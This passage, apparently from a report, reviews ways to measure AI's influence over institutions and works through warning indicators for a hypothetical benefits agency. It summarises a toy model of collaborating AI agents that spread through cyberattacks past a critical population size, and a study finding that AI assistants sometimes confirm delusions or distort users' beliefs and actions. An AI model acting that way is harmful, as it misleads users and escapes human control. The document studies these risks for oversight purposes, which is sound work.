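A coalition that wins a vote may still be unable to carry out the decision. In *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, a coalition has authority to carry out an action only if it holds everything needed for at least one feasible way of doing so. If the agency can pay claimants only through its supplier's software, the supplier belongs to every coalition that can make a payment, regardless of who has the legal right to decide. A reversibility trial should include paying at least a few claimants without the supplier.

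### Indicators from ecology

Moon and other RAND researchers have also looked to ecology for indicators. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators from ecological models of populations and ecosystems. Such models can reveal thresholds that are hard to notice by looking at any one AI system.

For example, a separate study, *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026), models a population of AI agents that gain resources through successful cyberattacks and lose members to defenders. If the agents can collaborate, additions outpace losses above a critical population size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each agent's weekly chance of adding another is 0.1 percent multiplied by the number of agents, and that defenders remove 10 percent of the agents each week. A population of 50 adds 5 percent and loses 10 percent each week, so it shrinks. A population above 100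 grows, and it grows faster as it gets larger. The study presents its model as a toy theory that is not meant to make precise predictions, but it recommends deploying agents gradually while estimating the critical size.

An ecological indicator can be used without working out who makes a decision, so it could be useful on the open internet, which has no board or voting rule. But a population can be large without influencing any institution, and a single system can decide almost everything an institution does. The benefits agency had one AI system in its first year and one in its sixth, so counting systems would have given no warning.

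## What data on AI use and labour income can show

Reversibility trials and randomised recommendations would measure AI influence directly, but few institutions are likely to run them soon. For now, anyone tracking AI influence has to use data that companies and governments already publish, mostly for other purposes. Most of these data measure adoption. Some come closer to measuring influence, but over individuals rather than institutions.

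### Conversations with an AI assistant

*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, was the first large study of whether conversations with an AI assistant weaken people's control over their own lives. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four researchers had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has inaccurate beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not authentically their own, or acts against their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince this person that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into putting economic needs above a forest they care about, or write a public comment for them that misstates their position.

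A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They rated each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. At the severe level:

- reality distortion potential means that the AI confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information
- value judgement distortion potential means that the user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI
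- action distortion potential means that the user hands over many decisions and actions in different parts of life.

They also rated four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely: treating the AI as an authority, becoming attached to it, depending on it, and being vulnerable, for example during a personal crisis.

A small AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with negligible relevance, such as purely technical ones. This screening kept almost 90 percent of the conversations that should have received a moderate or severe rating. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest, and more than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of the human rating. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

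Severe cases were rare. Reality distortion potential was the most common kind, at 0.076 percent, or about 1 conversation in 1,300. Each of the other two kinds occurred in more than 1 conversation in 10,000. About 1 conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. The researchers point out that for a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, 0.076 percent is 76,000 a day. Small classification errors matter when cases are this rare. The sample had about 1,140 conversations rated as severe for reality distortion potential, and if Opus wrongly gave that rating to only 0.03 percent of harmless conversations, about 450 of the 1,140 would be mistakes.

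The rates varied by subject. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind. The rate was about 5 percent for health and for society and culture, and below 1 percent for software development, which made up about 40 percent of all use.

Some transcripts contained signs that users had been affected. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018 percent, users had acted on the AI's advice in a way they regretted. Some had sent messages the AI had drafted and later felt that "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since people who regret a message later may never tell the AI.

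To look for a trend, the researchers used a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, particularly from about June 2025, although it stayed below 10 percent. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change in what people talked about cannot explain the whole increase. But the kind of user who leaves a rating may have changed. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 30 worrying ones and 500 complaints about failed tasks. If the AI improves and the complaints halve, the worrying share rises from 3 to 4 percent, although the number of worrying conversations is the same.

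Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They did so less often when they regretted what they had done, but still more often than average when they had adopted a false belief. User satisfaction is therefore a poor warning indicator, much like the benefits agency's waiting times, which improved as its officers stopped making decisions. The researchers also tested a preference model, which developers use in training to predict which answers people will like. They used 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, and choosing the answers the model scored highest did not change the rate of such replies much.

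The study's definition fits individuals better than institutions. It covers what happens to a person rather than what the person can still do, and it counts lost skills only if someone needs them to see reality clearly or act on their values. The measure could therefore miss a benefits agency's loss of every officer who can decide a claim unaided. The sample also covers only one company's consumer product, and each transcript is a single conversation, so the study could not show whether someone grew more dependent over several months. The researchers have published their prompts, so another developer, or an employer with a workplace assistant, could repeat the analysis.

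### What people delegate to Claude

Every few months, Anthropic also publishes the Economic Index, an account of what people use Claude for. It divides conversations into automation, in which the user hands over a task with little further input, and augmentation, in which the user works on it with the AI. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) also rates how much Claude decides for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. On average, Claude's autonomy was 0.37 points higher in its coding tool, Claude Code, than in its chat and office tools. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more of the work on the same kinds of task. For example, a typical blog post took 13 rounds of discussion in the chat and office tools but a single human prompt in Claude Code.

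When people move from one AI product to another, the data can look as if they have changed how they use AI. In September 2025, Anthropic found automation in 77 percent of business uses of its API, which connects Claude to a company's own software, but in only about 50 percent of conversations on its consumer website. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that coding was moving from the website to the API. Suppose that 50 of 100 website conversations are automated, and 20 of the automated ones move to the API. The website's automation rate falls to 30 out of 80, or 37.5 percent, although nobody is delegating less.

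Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring influence by estimating who makes the decisions in coding work. An AI model read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, listed the meaningful decisions in each, and attributed them to Claude or the user. On average, users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but 20 percent of those about how to do it. An institution could classify its own decisions the same way to see which ones its staff still make.

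However, a transcript shows who stated a decision, but not whether a different suggestion from the AI would have changed it. In the randomised trial at Anthropic, specialists usually chose the option that their AI agent favoured, and few mentioned the agent when they explained their choice. A model reading those transcripts might have attributed many of the choices to the specialists.

A simpler measure is whether people have enough time to read what AI produces. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. If a benefits officer has forty files to finish in a seven-hour day, and reading one properly takes half an hour, the officer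 can read only 14 of them. The measure can show that some files are going unread, though officers who have enough time may still not read them all.

### What companies tell their shareholders

Annual reports cover far more companies than any one AI developer's records. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used an AI model to classify passages about AI in 9,821 reports from 1,362 companies listed in the UK. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of reports that mentioned the company's own use of AI rose from 13.8 to 45.2 percent, and the share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8 to 41.2 percent.

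Few of the warnings were specific. Jaworski and Sutton called a passage substantive if it described how the risk arises and gave concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. Only 4.3 percent of the 2025 reports had risk disclosure that met this standard. In the full set of reports, they confirmed only four that described actual harm caused by AI. Companies have little reason to voluntarily tell investors about such incidents, so this count is almost no evidence of how often they happen.

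In a test on 474 passages, the classifier found 97 percent of the mentions of AI adoption, but 43 percent of the passages it labelled as adoption did not describe it. The trend could still be right if the error rate stayed about the same over time, but nobody tested passages from the earliest years.

Jaworski and Sutton warn that "disclosure is not exposure". Among data infrastructure companies, 55 percent of the 2025 reports mentioned using AI but only 10 percent mentioned it as a risk. With just 20 reports, it is hard to tell whether this reflects complacency, custom or chance. Supplier names may be the most useful information for tracking dependence, because if many institutions depend on one supplier, a single software update could change decisions at all of them. Microsoft appeared in 98 of the 2025 reports, about twice as many as Google, the next most common, but fewer than a fifth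 of the reports named any supplier.

### Government registers of AI

US federal agencies must publish an annual list of their AI uses, excluding defence and intelligence. They reported 3,611 uses for 2025. The rate of growth depends on the baseline. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an increase of 105 percent, from 1,757. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69 percent, implying a baseline of about 2,100. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that only 1,818 of the 3,611 uses were deployed or in pilot projects.

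Some of the growth came from changes in reporting. NASA's list grew from 18 uses to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the total increase in Brookings' figures. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that the agency had begun to report research projects and had not greatly changed its use of AI.

In 2024, the register recorded something close to influence, because agencies had to identify systems affecting people's rights or safety that "control or significantly influence" outcomes. The Trump administration replaced this test with a "high-impact" category for systems that are "the principal basis" for an outcome. The system used by the hypothetical benefits agency in its third year would probably have met the older test. Under the newer one, the agency could argue that the officer's judgement is the principal basis for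 each decision, since an officer approves every recommendation.

Real agencies have made similar arguments. Brookings compared more than 1,000 uses that appeared in both years and found 32 that had lost their high-risk label, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. In more than half of these cases, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, told FedScoop it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That would be a better question for a register, although the answer would be yes for many harmless systems.

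The register can also omit individual uses of common software. Under the White House budget office's (OMB's) *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies must certify that they use certain commercial products but need not describe each use unless it is high-impact. The register might therefore not show that an official asked a chatbot whether to refuse a claim.

The British equivalent, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, collects more useful information. It covers tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions affecting it. Departments must explain how a tool fits into a decision and how people review its output. But they were slow to comply. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records in January 2025, about a year after the government made them mandatory for central departments. The number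 has since grown, but a missing record is still weak evidence that a department has no such tool.

Both registers depend on officials describing their own systems accurately. GAO, the US government's audit office, once told fifteen agencies to correct their lists. An outside team could make the registers more useful by checking a few entries each year to see whether the human review they describe takes place.

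### A country's capacity to recover

Registers do not show whether a country could manage if its AI systems failed. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring this with three groups of indicators: vulnerability, the conditions that expose a society to harm; coping capacity, its ability to respond straight away; and adaptive capacity, its longer-term preparations. The prototype covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, not AI influence, but its categories would fit the benefits agency well. The less able the agency is to pay claims without the system, the more vulnerable it is. Officers who can decide claims unaided give it coping capacity, and its training programme gives it adaptive capacity.

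Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia and found gaps in areas such as medical stockpiles. They could not judge whether the country was resilient enough because they had no agreed standard of good performance and no scores for other countries. An agency can avoid part of this difficulty by comparing its performance with its past performance.

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) extends the framework to companies that supply AI agents. It treats customers' growing dependence on a product as a contribution to society's vulnerability, which the original framework leaves out. Its indicators were tried on Microsoft's public documents, so the results have the same weakness as annual reports.

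Tax revenue as a share of GDP, which Gandhi and colleagues suggest in the original framework as a sign of a capable state, could also mislead. A state that raised all its revenue from AI profits would score as well as one that raised the same amount from wages, but it would depend much less on its citizens.

### Labour's share of income and taxes

Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms and governments serve people partly because they need them, and economic statistics offer a rough measure of that need. Labour's share of income is the part that goes to workers as pay and benefits rather than to owners as profit, interest and rent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8 percent for American business outside farming in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The International Labour Organization estimates that it fell by 1.6 percentage points worldwide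 between 2004 and 2024.

AI cannot explain most of the decline in labour's share of American income, because much of it came before 2012. The share was above 60 percent for most of the second half of the twentieth century. *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin, 2013) attributes about a third of the decline it studied to the way statisticians estimate the earnings of the self-employed, and gives the movement of labour-intensive work abroad as a leading explanation for the rest. Other economists emphasise the growth of large, very profitable firms that employ relatively few people. Any of these causes could produce a further fall, so a fall would be weak evidence of AI influence.

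The labour share is also slow to respond. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring. If an organisation stops hiring and 5 percent of its staff leave each year, it still has 77 percent of its original staff after five years. In the benefits agency's third year, every officer could still have been on full salary while the system settled most claims. National accounts would be especially slow to show this in a public agency, because statisticians value most government services by what they cost to provide, and much of that cost is pay.

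Tax data can show how much a state depends on labour income. In the 2025 fiscal year, individual income taxes and payroll taxes provided about 84 percent of US federal revenue, and the corporate income tax about 9 percent. The 84 percent overstates dependence on workers because people also pay income tax on dividends, capital gains and business profits. Still, the federal government would lose a great deal of revenue if wages collapsed, so for now it has a strong reason to care about employment. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, personal income taxes and social security contributions provide about half of tax revenue on average.

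Labour's share of tax revenue depends on tax law as much as on the economy. Suppose labour receives 60 percent of national income and pays 30 percent of it in tax, while capital receives 40 percent and pays 15 percent. Tax revenue is then 24 percent of national income, and labour provides 18 of those 24 points, or 75 percent. If labour's share of income falls to 50 percent, it provides 15 of 22.5 points, or 67 percent. But labour's share of revenue also falls to 67 percent if its share of income stays at 60 percent and the government raises the tax on capital to 22.5 percent. A low share also need not mean that citizens have lost influence. Norway, for example, earns a large income from oil and remains a democracy.

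These statistics are still worth following, because a rise in labour's share of income and taxes over many years would be hard to reconcile with gradual disempowerment. They are better suited to testing the theory for a whole economy than to warning one institution.

### Telling empowering use from disempowering use

The sources differ in how often they appear and who controls them, as well as in what they measure:

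| Source | What it counts | How often it appears | Who controls the data | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Who's in Charge?* | Conversations that could distort beliefs, values or actions | One study | Anthropic | Influence over individuals |
| Economic Index | Tasks people give to Claude | Every few months | Anthropic | Adoption and some delegation |
| AI Risk Observatory | Statements about AI in annual reports | Reports are yearly | Companies write the reports; researchers publish the classifications | Disclosed adoption and risk |
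| US federal inventory | Uses of AI that agencies report | Yearly | Agencies and OMB | Adoption |
| UK transparency records | Tools that affect decisions or deal with the public | No fixed schedule | Departments | Officials' descriptions of influence |
| Societal Capacity Assessment Framework | Conditions that help a society withstand harm | One trial | Whoever makes the assessment | Capacity to recover |
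| Labour's share of income and taxes | Pay, and the taxes on it | Quarterly or yearly | Statistics offices and finance ministries | Economic dependence on people |

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short online post, argues that many proposed measures cannot distinguish uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. If everyone has AI write all their code, for example, they may have lost control of their software or may just be getting more done.

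Anthropic's coding data support the objection. An expert's prompt led Claude to take about 12 actions, compared with about 5 for a novice's, so by this count experts delegated more. But experts also gave more precise instructions, and their sessions were about twice as likely to end in a success that Anthropic could verify. A warning indicator based on the number of AI actions would therefore have shown the most concern for experts, even though they had the firmest control.

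The post suggests adding other evidence, including interviews. Interviews can reveal what a log does not record, such as an officer who disagrees with the system but has given up saying so. They are less reliable for measuring influence, because people often don't notice it. Anthropic's June survey of about 9,700 Claude users found that those who automated more were more optimistic about their pay and job security, and reported learning from AI at about the same rate as everyone else. Anthropic cautions that skills can erode while people report that they are learning.

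Another suggestion is to test whether people can predict what a system will do. An inspector could give benefits officers a file, ask what the system will recommend, then change one fact and ask again. The officers' scores need to be compared with the score from always guessing the most common outcome. If the system refuses 70 percent of claims, an officer who always answers "refuse" will be right 70 percent of the time without understanding anything. Officers who do much better probably understand the system well enough to notice when it behaves strangely. But the test doesn't show whether they can control the system, since an officer might foresee every wrongful refusal and have no power to prevent any of them.

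### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The post's most useful suggestion is a seeded-error test, which the benefits agency could run on its officers. An outside team would take files whose correct outcome it has established, change the system's recommendation to a wrong one, and mix the files into an officer's ordinary work. If the officer approved the wrong recommendation, the team would stop the decision before it reached a claimant. Airports use a similar method, in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage to see whether screeners notice.

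The test comes close to the definition of influence because the team changes the AI's output and sees whether the outcome changes too. It can also show whether the overrule rate is falling because the system has improved or because officers have stopped reading.

The catch rate alone is not enough. An officer who rejected 30 percent of recommendations at random would catch about 30 percent of the planted errors without exercising any judgement. The team should therefore also count how often officers reject sound recommendations:

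review effect = share of planted errors rejected − share of sound recommendations rejected

An officer who rejects recommendations at random scores zero. One who rejects 30 percent of planted errors and 2 percent of sound recommendations scores 28 points, which shows that the officer is actually reviewing them, though not much.

Small tests give imprecise results. If officers at the northern office miss 14 of 20 planted errors, the observed miss rate is 70 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 46 to 88 percent. With 70 misses out of 100, the interval would run from about 60 to 79 percent. A director could reasonably order a closer look after 20 files, but should want more data before concluding that the office has become worse at catching errors since last year.

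Planting many errors would produce a precise result faster, but officers who meet planted errors every hour will probably become more alert than usual, and the test would then overstate how many errors they normally catch. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people searching images resembling X-rays of luggage missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one in a hundred did. If the team plants one error in every 200 files, an officer who handles forty files a day will see about one a week, and an office of 20 officers will need about five weeks to reach 100 planted errors.

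The errors also have to resemble those the system makes. A wrong date of birth is easy to plant and to spot. A recommendation that gives too little weight to a doctor's letter is harder to construct, because experts may disagree about the right answer, but it may be much closer to how the system fails. Past appeals are a good source of realistic examples. Where more than one outcome is defensible, the agency can randomly vary the recommendation instead of planting an error.

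### Errors that people find and do not correct

A reply to the post points out that planted errors mostly test for expected kinds of failure and miss the institutional incentives that make oversight fail even when it could succeed. An organisation may respond to a problem too slowly, or not at all because it fears liability.

Suppose officers at the benefits agency notice that the system often misreads psychiatric reports. They correct the files in front of them, so they do well on the seeded-error test. But their manager does not report the fault because that would delay a deadline. If the agency's lawyers did learn of the fault, they might worry that fixing it would mean admitting hundreds of earlier refusals were wrong. The system would keep making the same mistake, and busier officers in other offices would approve it.

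An agency can notice most faults and still fix very few. If officers notice 80 percent of faults, report half of those they notice, and managers fix a quarter of those reported, the agency fixes only 10 percent. Training officers to notice every fault would raise this to 12.5 percent, while getting managers to fix every reported fault would raise it to 40 percent.

The US inventories suggest that the steps after identifying a high-impact system deserve attention. Agencies had identified these systems, and OMB had told them what to report about testing, monitoring and appeals. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact systems in use still lacked some of the required information about how agencies were managing the risks. The agencies may have had safeguards they didn't report, but identifying a risky system was not enough to get them to report everything OMB required.

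An outside team could test these steps by planting the same fault in several files and recording whether anyone reports the pattern, who receives the report, and how long a response takes. The team should also trace real errors, since managers might treat a planted fault as an exercise. For example, it could check 20 refusals that a tribunal overturned last year to find out whether anyone at the agency had noticed the problem earlier, what they did, and whether the system would still make the same recommendation today.

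## A worked indicator set for a benefits agency

The hypothetical benefits agency could set up its warning indicators at the start of its third year, when its AI system is about to put a recommendation at the top of every file. All the agency's numbers are invented, including the probabilities. The agency has 45 officers in three offices. Each officer handles 40 files a day, for a total of 9,000 claims a week. The system sorts the claims by how likely they are to succeed and drafts the decisions. It has also started proposing changes to the agency's rules, such as what medical evidence a claimant must send.

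The indicators have to help someone tell whether officials still decide or only approve the system's output. Officials who still decide use the output but would reject it if it were wrong. If they only approve, a different output would usually have become the agency's decision.

An official assurance that staff make the decisions has a diagnostic value close to 1, because officials would probably give it even if officers had stopped deciding. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Britain's benefits department is testing an AI model that picks out claims for review, and that the department says staff will make all the decisions. *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) reports a similar assurance from American officials about veterans' claims, although a member of Congress said that some employees were getting incorrect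 information from the tools. Both departments may be right about their own staff.

### Preconditions and indicators

Reasoning backwards from the hypothesis that officials only approve gives four preconditions:

- Officers let wrong recommendations through.
- Officers go along with the ranking, so a claim's place in the queue affects whether it succeeds.
- Policy staff adopt the system's proposed rules without seriously considering others.
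- Managers leave the system uncorrected when it keeps making the same mistake.

If one of these is false, people are still deciding something. Officers might approve every recommendation while policy staff rewrite most of the proposed rules, so the agency should judge each task separately.

The agency also needs to know whether it could manage without the system, because this determines whether it could recover if the other indicators turned out badly. The system can have influence even if the agency could manage without it, since officers who approve everything it recommends may still have the skills to decide cases themselves.

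These considerations lead to six indicators:

| Indicator | Measure | Source | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | Share of planted wrong recommendations that officers reject | Seeded-error tests by an outside team, in one file out of 200 | 90% |
| Files read | Share of files in which the officer opens the medical evidence before deciding | Software logs | 95% |
| Effect of the ranking | Gap in success rate between low-ranked claims moved to the top at random and those left at the bottom | Quarterly trial by inspectors | 2 points |
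| Rule proposals | Share of the system's proposals that the policy board adopts unchanged | Board minutes | 40%, the rate for staff proposals before AI |
| Faults fixed | Share of recurring faults that the agency corrects within 60 days | Tribunal rulings and software change records | 70% |
| Unaided capacity | Claims a week that staff could decide without the system | Unannounced reversibility trials | 3,000 |

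Each indicator also needs an innocent explanation for someone to check, an owner who must respond, and a response that grows with the problem:

| Indicator | Innocent explanation | Owner | Graded response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | The planted errors have become harder to spot | Head of decisions | Officers decide some files before seeing the recommendation: none while they catch over 80%, rising to a quarter of files at 40% |
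| Files read | More claims are simple renewals | Operations manager | Cut each officer's daily caseload by one file for every point below 90% |
| Effect of the ranking | Chance, if the trial is small | Head of intake | Handle some claims in order of arrival: a tenth at a gap of 5 points, half at 15 |
| Rule proposals | Most proposals are minor corrections | Policy director | Staff write their own options first: for a tenth of proposals at 60%, half at 80% |
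| Faults fixed | The supplier is about to replace the faulty component | Technical manager | Add no new features below 50%; stop recommendations on affected claims below 30% |
| Unaided capacity | Experienced officers were on leave | Staffing director | Fill every vacancy below 3,000; give the system no new tasks below 2,000 |

The list omits the overrule rate because the rate falls both when the system improves and when officers stop thinking. The agency should still record every overruled recommendation and the officer's reason, as Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), expects in *Human review*. The reasons can show which kinds of error officers notice and when officers are avoiding disagreement. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a workshop exercise about Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers on benefits. In one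 scenario, a participant suggested that caseworkers might hesitate to disagree with Avola because they would have to write a report for quality-assurance staff. Nobody had measured whether this happens.

An average catch rate can hide a difference between approvals and refusals. In the ICO's example from recruitment, a hiring manager carefully considers a successful candidate but rejects another with a click because of a low automated score. If the team plants equal numbers of wrong approvals and wrong refusals, and officers at the benefits agency catch 98 percent of the approvals but 82 percent of the refusals, the overall figure is a reassuring 90 percent. The agency should report the two rates separately, since wrong refusals do more harm to claimants.

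### Checking the innocent explanation

Planted errors are the most informative of the six measures, but a low catch rate alone does not show that officers are deferring to the system, because they might have got the same files wrong without it. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs in social services* with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for food benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult questions about the rules. Some saw no suggestions, while the others saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot, some of which were deliberately wrong.

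On questions where the chatbot sometimes gave a wrong answer, caseworkers without suggestions were right only 38 percent of the time. A wrong suggestion lowered this by 18 points, to 20 percent, so most of the errors that followed wrong suggestions would have happened anyway. On the easy questions, where most caseworkers did well alone, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds.

The benefits agency can make the same comparison by removing the recommendation from some of its test files. If officers do worse both with and without a recommendation, the files have probably become harder. If they do worse only when they see a wrong recommendation, they have probably started to defer to it.

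Asking officers how good the system is would be a poor substitute. The caseworkers' opinions of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a similar result for 20 doctors who reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients. On average, they missed two-thirds of the drafts that contained errors, yet 90 percent of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

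Deferring to an AI system can also be the better policy. Chatbots that were at least 96 percent accurate raised caseworkers' overall accuracy from 49 to 76 percent, and caseworkers would have done even better if they had followed the suggestions more often. So even if the agency found that its officers were deferring to the system, someone would still have to judge whether claimants were worse off.

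### How much a result should change the estimate

Suppose that the agency's inspector starts with a 10 percent probability that officials only approve. Bayes' rule gives the probability after a new observation:

probability after = (p × a) ÷ [(p × a) + ((1 − p) × b)]

Here p is the probability before the observation, a is the chance of the observation if officials only approve, and b is its chance if they still decide. The ratio a/b is the diagnostic value.

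The inspector first learns that the agency uses AI heavily. This is 90 percent likely if officials only approve, but it is also 80 percent likely if they still decide:

(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ [(0.10 × 0.90) + (0.90 × 0.80)] = 0.09 ÷ 0.81 = 11%

The estimate has hardly moved. Now suppose that the inspector instead learns of a fall in the share of planted errors that officers catch. The inspector thinks this is 60 percent likely if officials only approve and 15 percent likely if they still decide:

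(0.10 × 0.60) ÷ [(0.10 × 0.60) + (0.90 × 0.15)] = 0.06 ÷ 0.195 = 31%

If the catch rate had held steady, the same rule would have lowered the estimate from 10 to 5 percent. The agency should report that result too.

A second signal that is equally strong and independent of the first would raise the estimate from 31 to 64 percent. The inspector starts with odds of 1 to 9, and each signal multiplies them by 4, giving 16 to 9 after both. The effect of the ranking might provide such a signal, because it comes from different files and a different test.

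If the head of decisions and the outside team both report the same fall in planted errors caught, the duplicate report leaves the estimate at 31 percent, because it was certain to arrive whichever hypothesis is true.

Most real signals are somewhere in between. A heavier caseload could reduce both the share of files officers read and the share of errors they catch. Suppose that once the catch rate has fallen, a fall in files read is 80 percent likely if officials only approve and 40 percent likely if they still decide. The fall in files read then doubles the odds instead of quadrupling them, and the estimate rises to 47 percent. The inspector should ask how likely each new signal was given the signals already seen, because multiplying the full values would exaggerate the danger.

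The result also depends on the starting estimate of 10 percent. If the agency started at 2 percent, the same two independent signals would raise the estimate only to about 25 percent. The agency could replace its guess with the share of similar offices in which outside inspectors have found that officers no longer make the decisions. It should also show the results for a lower and a higher starting estimate, so that both sceptical and worried managers can see how much the evidence should change their views.

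### The price of a long list

Adding indicators increases the chance of a false alarm. If 20 independent indicators each have a 5 percent chance of giving a false alarm in a year, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

With six indicators, the chance of a false alarm each year is 26 percent. Tracking all six separately in the agency's three offices would create 18 measures and raise that chance to 60 percent. The agency should split a measure only where the difference would change what someone does, as it would for refusals and approvals.

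A single signal should therefore lead to a closer look, and more disruptive responses should wait for a second, independent signal. With six indicators, the chance of two or more false alarms in the same year is only about 3 percent. Waiting also delays action, so this rule should not apply to minor responses such as cutting the caseload by a file or two.

### Detecting slow drift

Suppose officers catch 90 percent of planted errors at first, and this rate falls by 2 points every quarter. An alarm that sounds when the rate falls by 5 points in one quarter will never sound, even though the rate will have fallen to 70 percent after ten quarters.

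A cumulative sum, a method that the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small shortfalls from a fixed baseline. Each quarter the agency calculates:

new total = old total + (90 − catch rate) − 1

If the result is negative, the total returns to zero. The 1 is an allowance that stops trivial shortfalls from accumulating. The alarm sounds when the total passes a limit of 8:

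| Quarter | Catch rate | Fall since last quarter | Shortfall from 90 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 2 | 2 | 0 + 2 − 1 = 1 |
| 2 | 86% | 2 | 4 | 1 + 4 − 1 = 4 |
| 3 | 84% | 2 | 6 | 4 + 6 − 1 = 9 |

The alarm sounds in the third quarter. The graded response for this indicator begins when the catch rate drops below 80 percent, which is still more than six months away, so the head of decisions has time to look for the cause.

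An alarm set at 5 points below the baseline would also have sounded in the third quarter. The cumulative sum is better at detecting a small fall that persists. If the catch rate dropped to 87 percent and stayed there, the fixed alarm would not sound, but the cumulative sum would grow by 2 each quarter and pass its limit in the fifth.

According to figures from JMP, a statistical software maker, when the average of a measurement shifts by half a standard deviation, a cumulative sum takes 38 samples on average to detect it, compared with 155 for a limit on single readings. The cumulative sum also gives slightly fewer false alarms. The limit on single readings detects very large shifts a little faster, so the agency should keep its 5-point alarm for a sudden collapse.

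Hospitals have used the method on data they already collect. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, tried it on births at a hospital in Bristol. The share of babies with a low Apgar score, a quick rating of a newborn's condition, rose from 0.44 percent in 2001–2004 to 0.67 percent in 2005. This meant 27 babies instead of the expected 17 or so, a difference easy to overlook from week to week, but the charts signalled four times during the year.

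Raising the chart's limit reduces false alarms but delays detection. For women giving birth for the first time, the hospital's chart would give a false alarm about once in 1,730 births and take about 710 births to detect a 50 percent rise in the odds of a low score. A higher limit would give one false alarm in 4,420 births but take 1,300 births to detect the same rise. Sibanda and Sibanda preferred the lower limit because missing a real decline would be worse than a false alarm. They also advise checking the data first, since a signal shows only that the recorded rate has changed.

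### How many errors to plant

The cumulative sum in the example treats each catch rate as exact, but a real one depends on which files the outside team happens to choose. If the agency wants to tell a fall from 90 to 80 percent apart from chance, it needs about this many planted errors in each period:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [(0.9 × 0.1) + (0.8 × 0.2)] ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)² = 196

The 1.96 sets a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and the 0.84 sets an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The term in square brackets measures how much the two rates vary by chance. Detecting a fall of only 5 points would take about 680 planted errors per period, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number required, though the smaller variation reduces it somewhat.

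The agency can plant about 200 errors per office each quarter. Planting one in every 200 files comes to 45 a week, or 585 a quarter, which is 195 for each of the three offices. If each error takes an hour to prepare and intercept, the work needs slightly more than one full-time person. Smaller tests would make the cumulative sum unreliable. Chance alone would set off the alarm at an office about once in 45 years with 200 planted errors a quarter, but about once in four years with 50.

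The baseline needs even more data, because any mistake in it enters the total every quarter. If officers actually catch 88 percent of planted errors but the agency has recorded 90, the total will rise by 1 point a quarter and eventually set off the alarm, even though nothing has changed. A baseline from 800 planted errors would usually be within about 2 points of the true rate. The team should plant errors as rarely while setting the baseline as it does afterwards, because officers who see them more often will catch a larger share.

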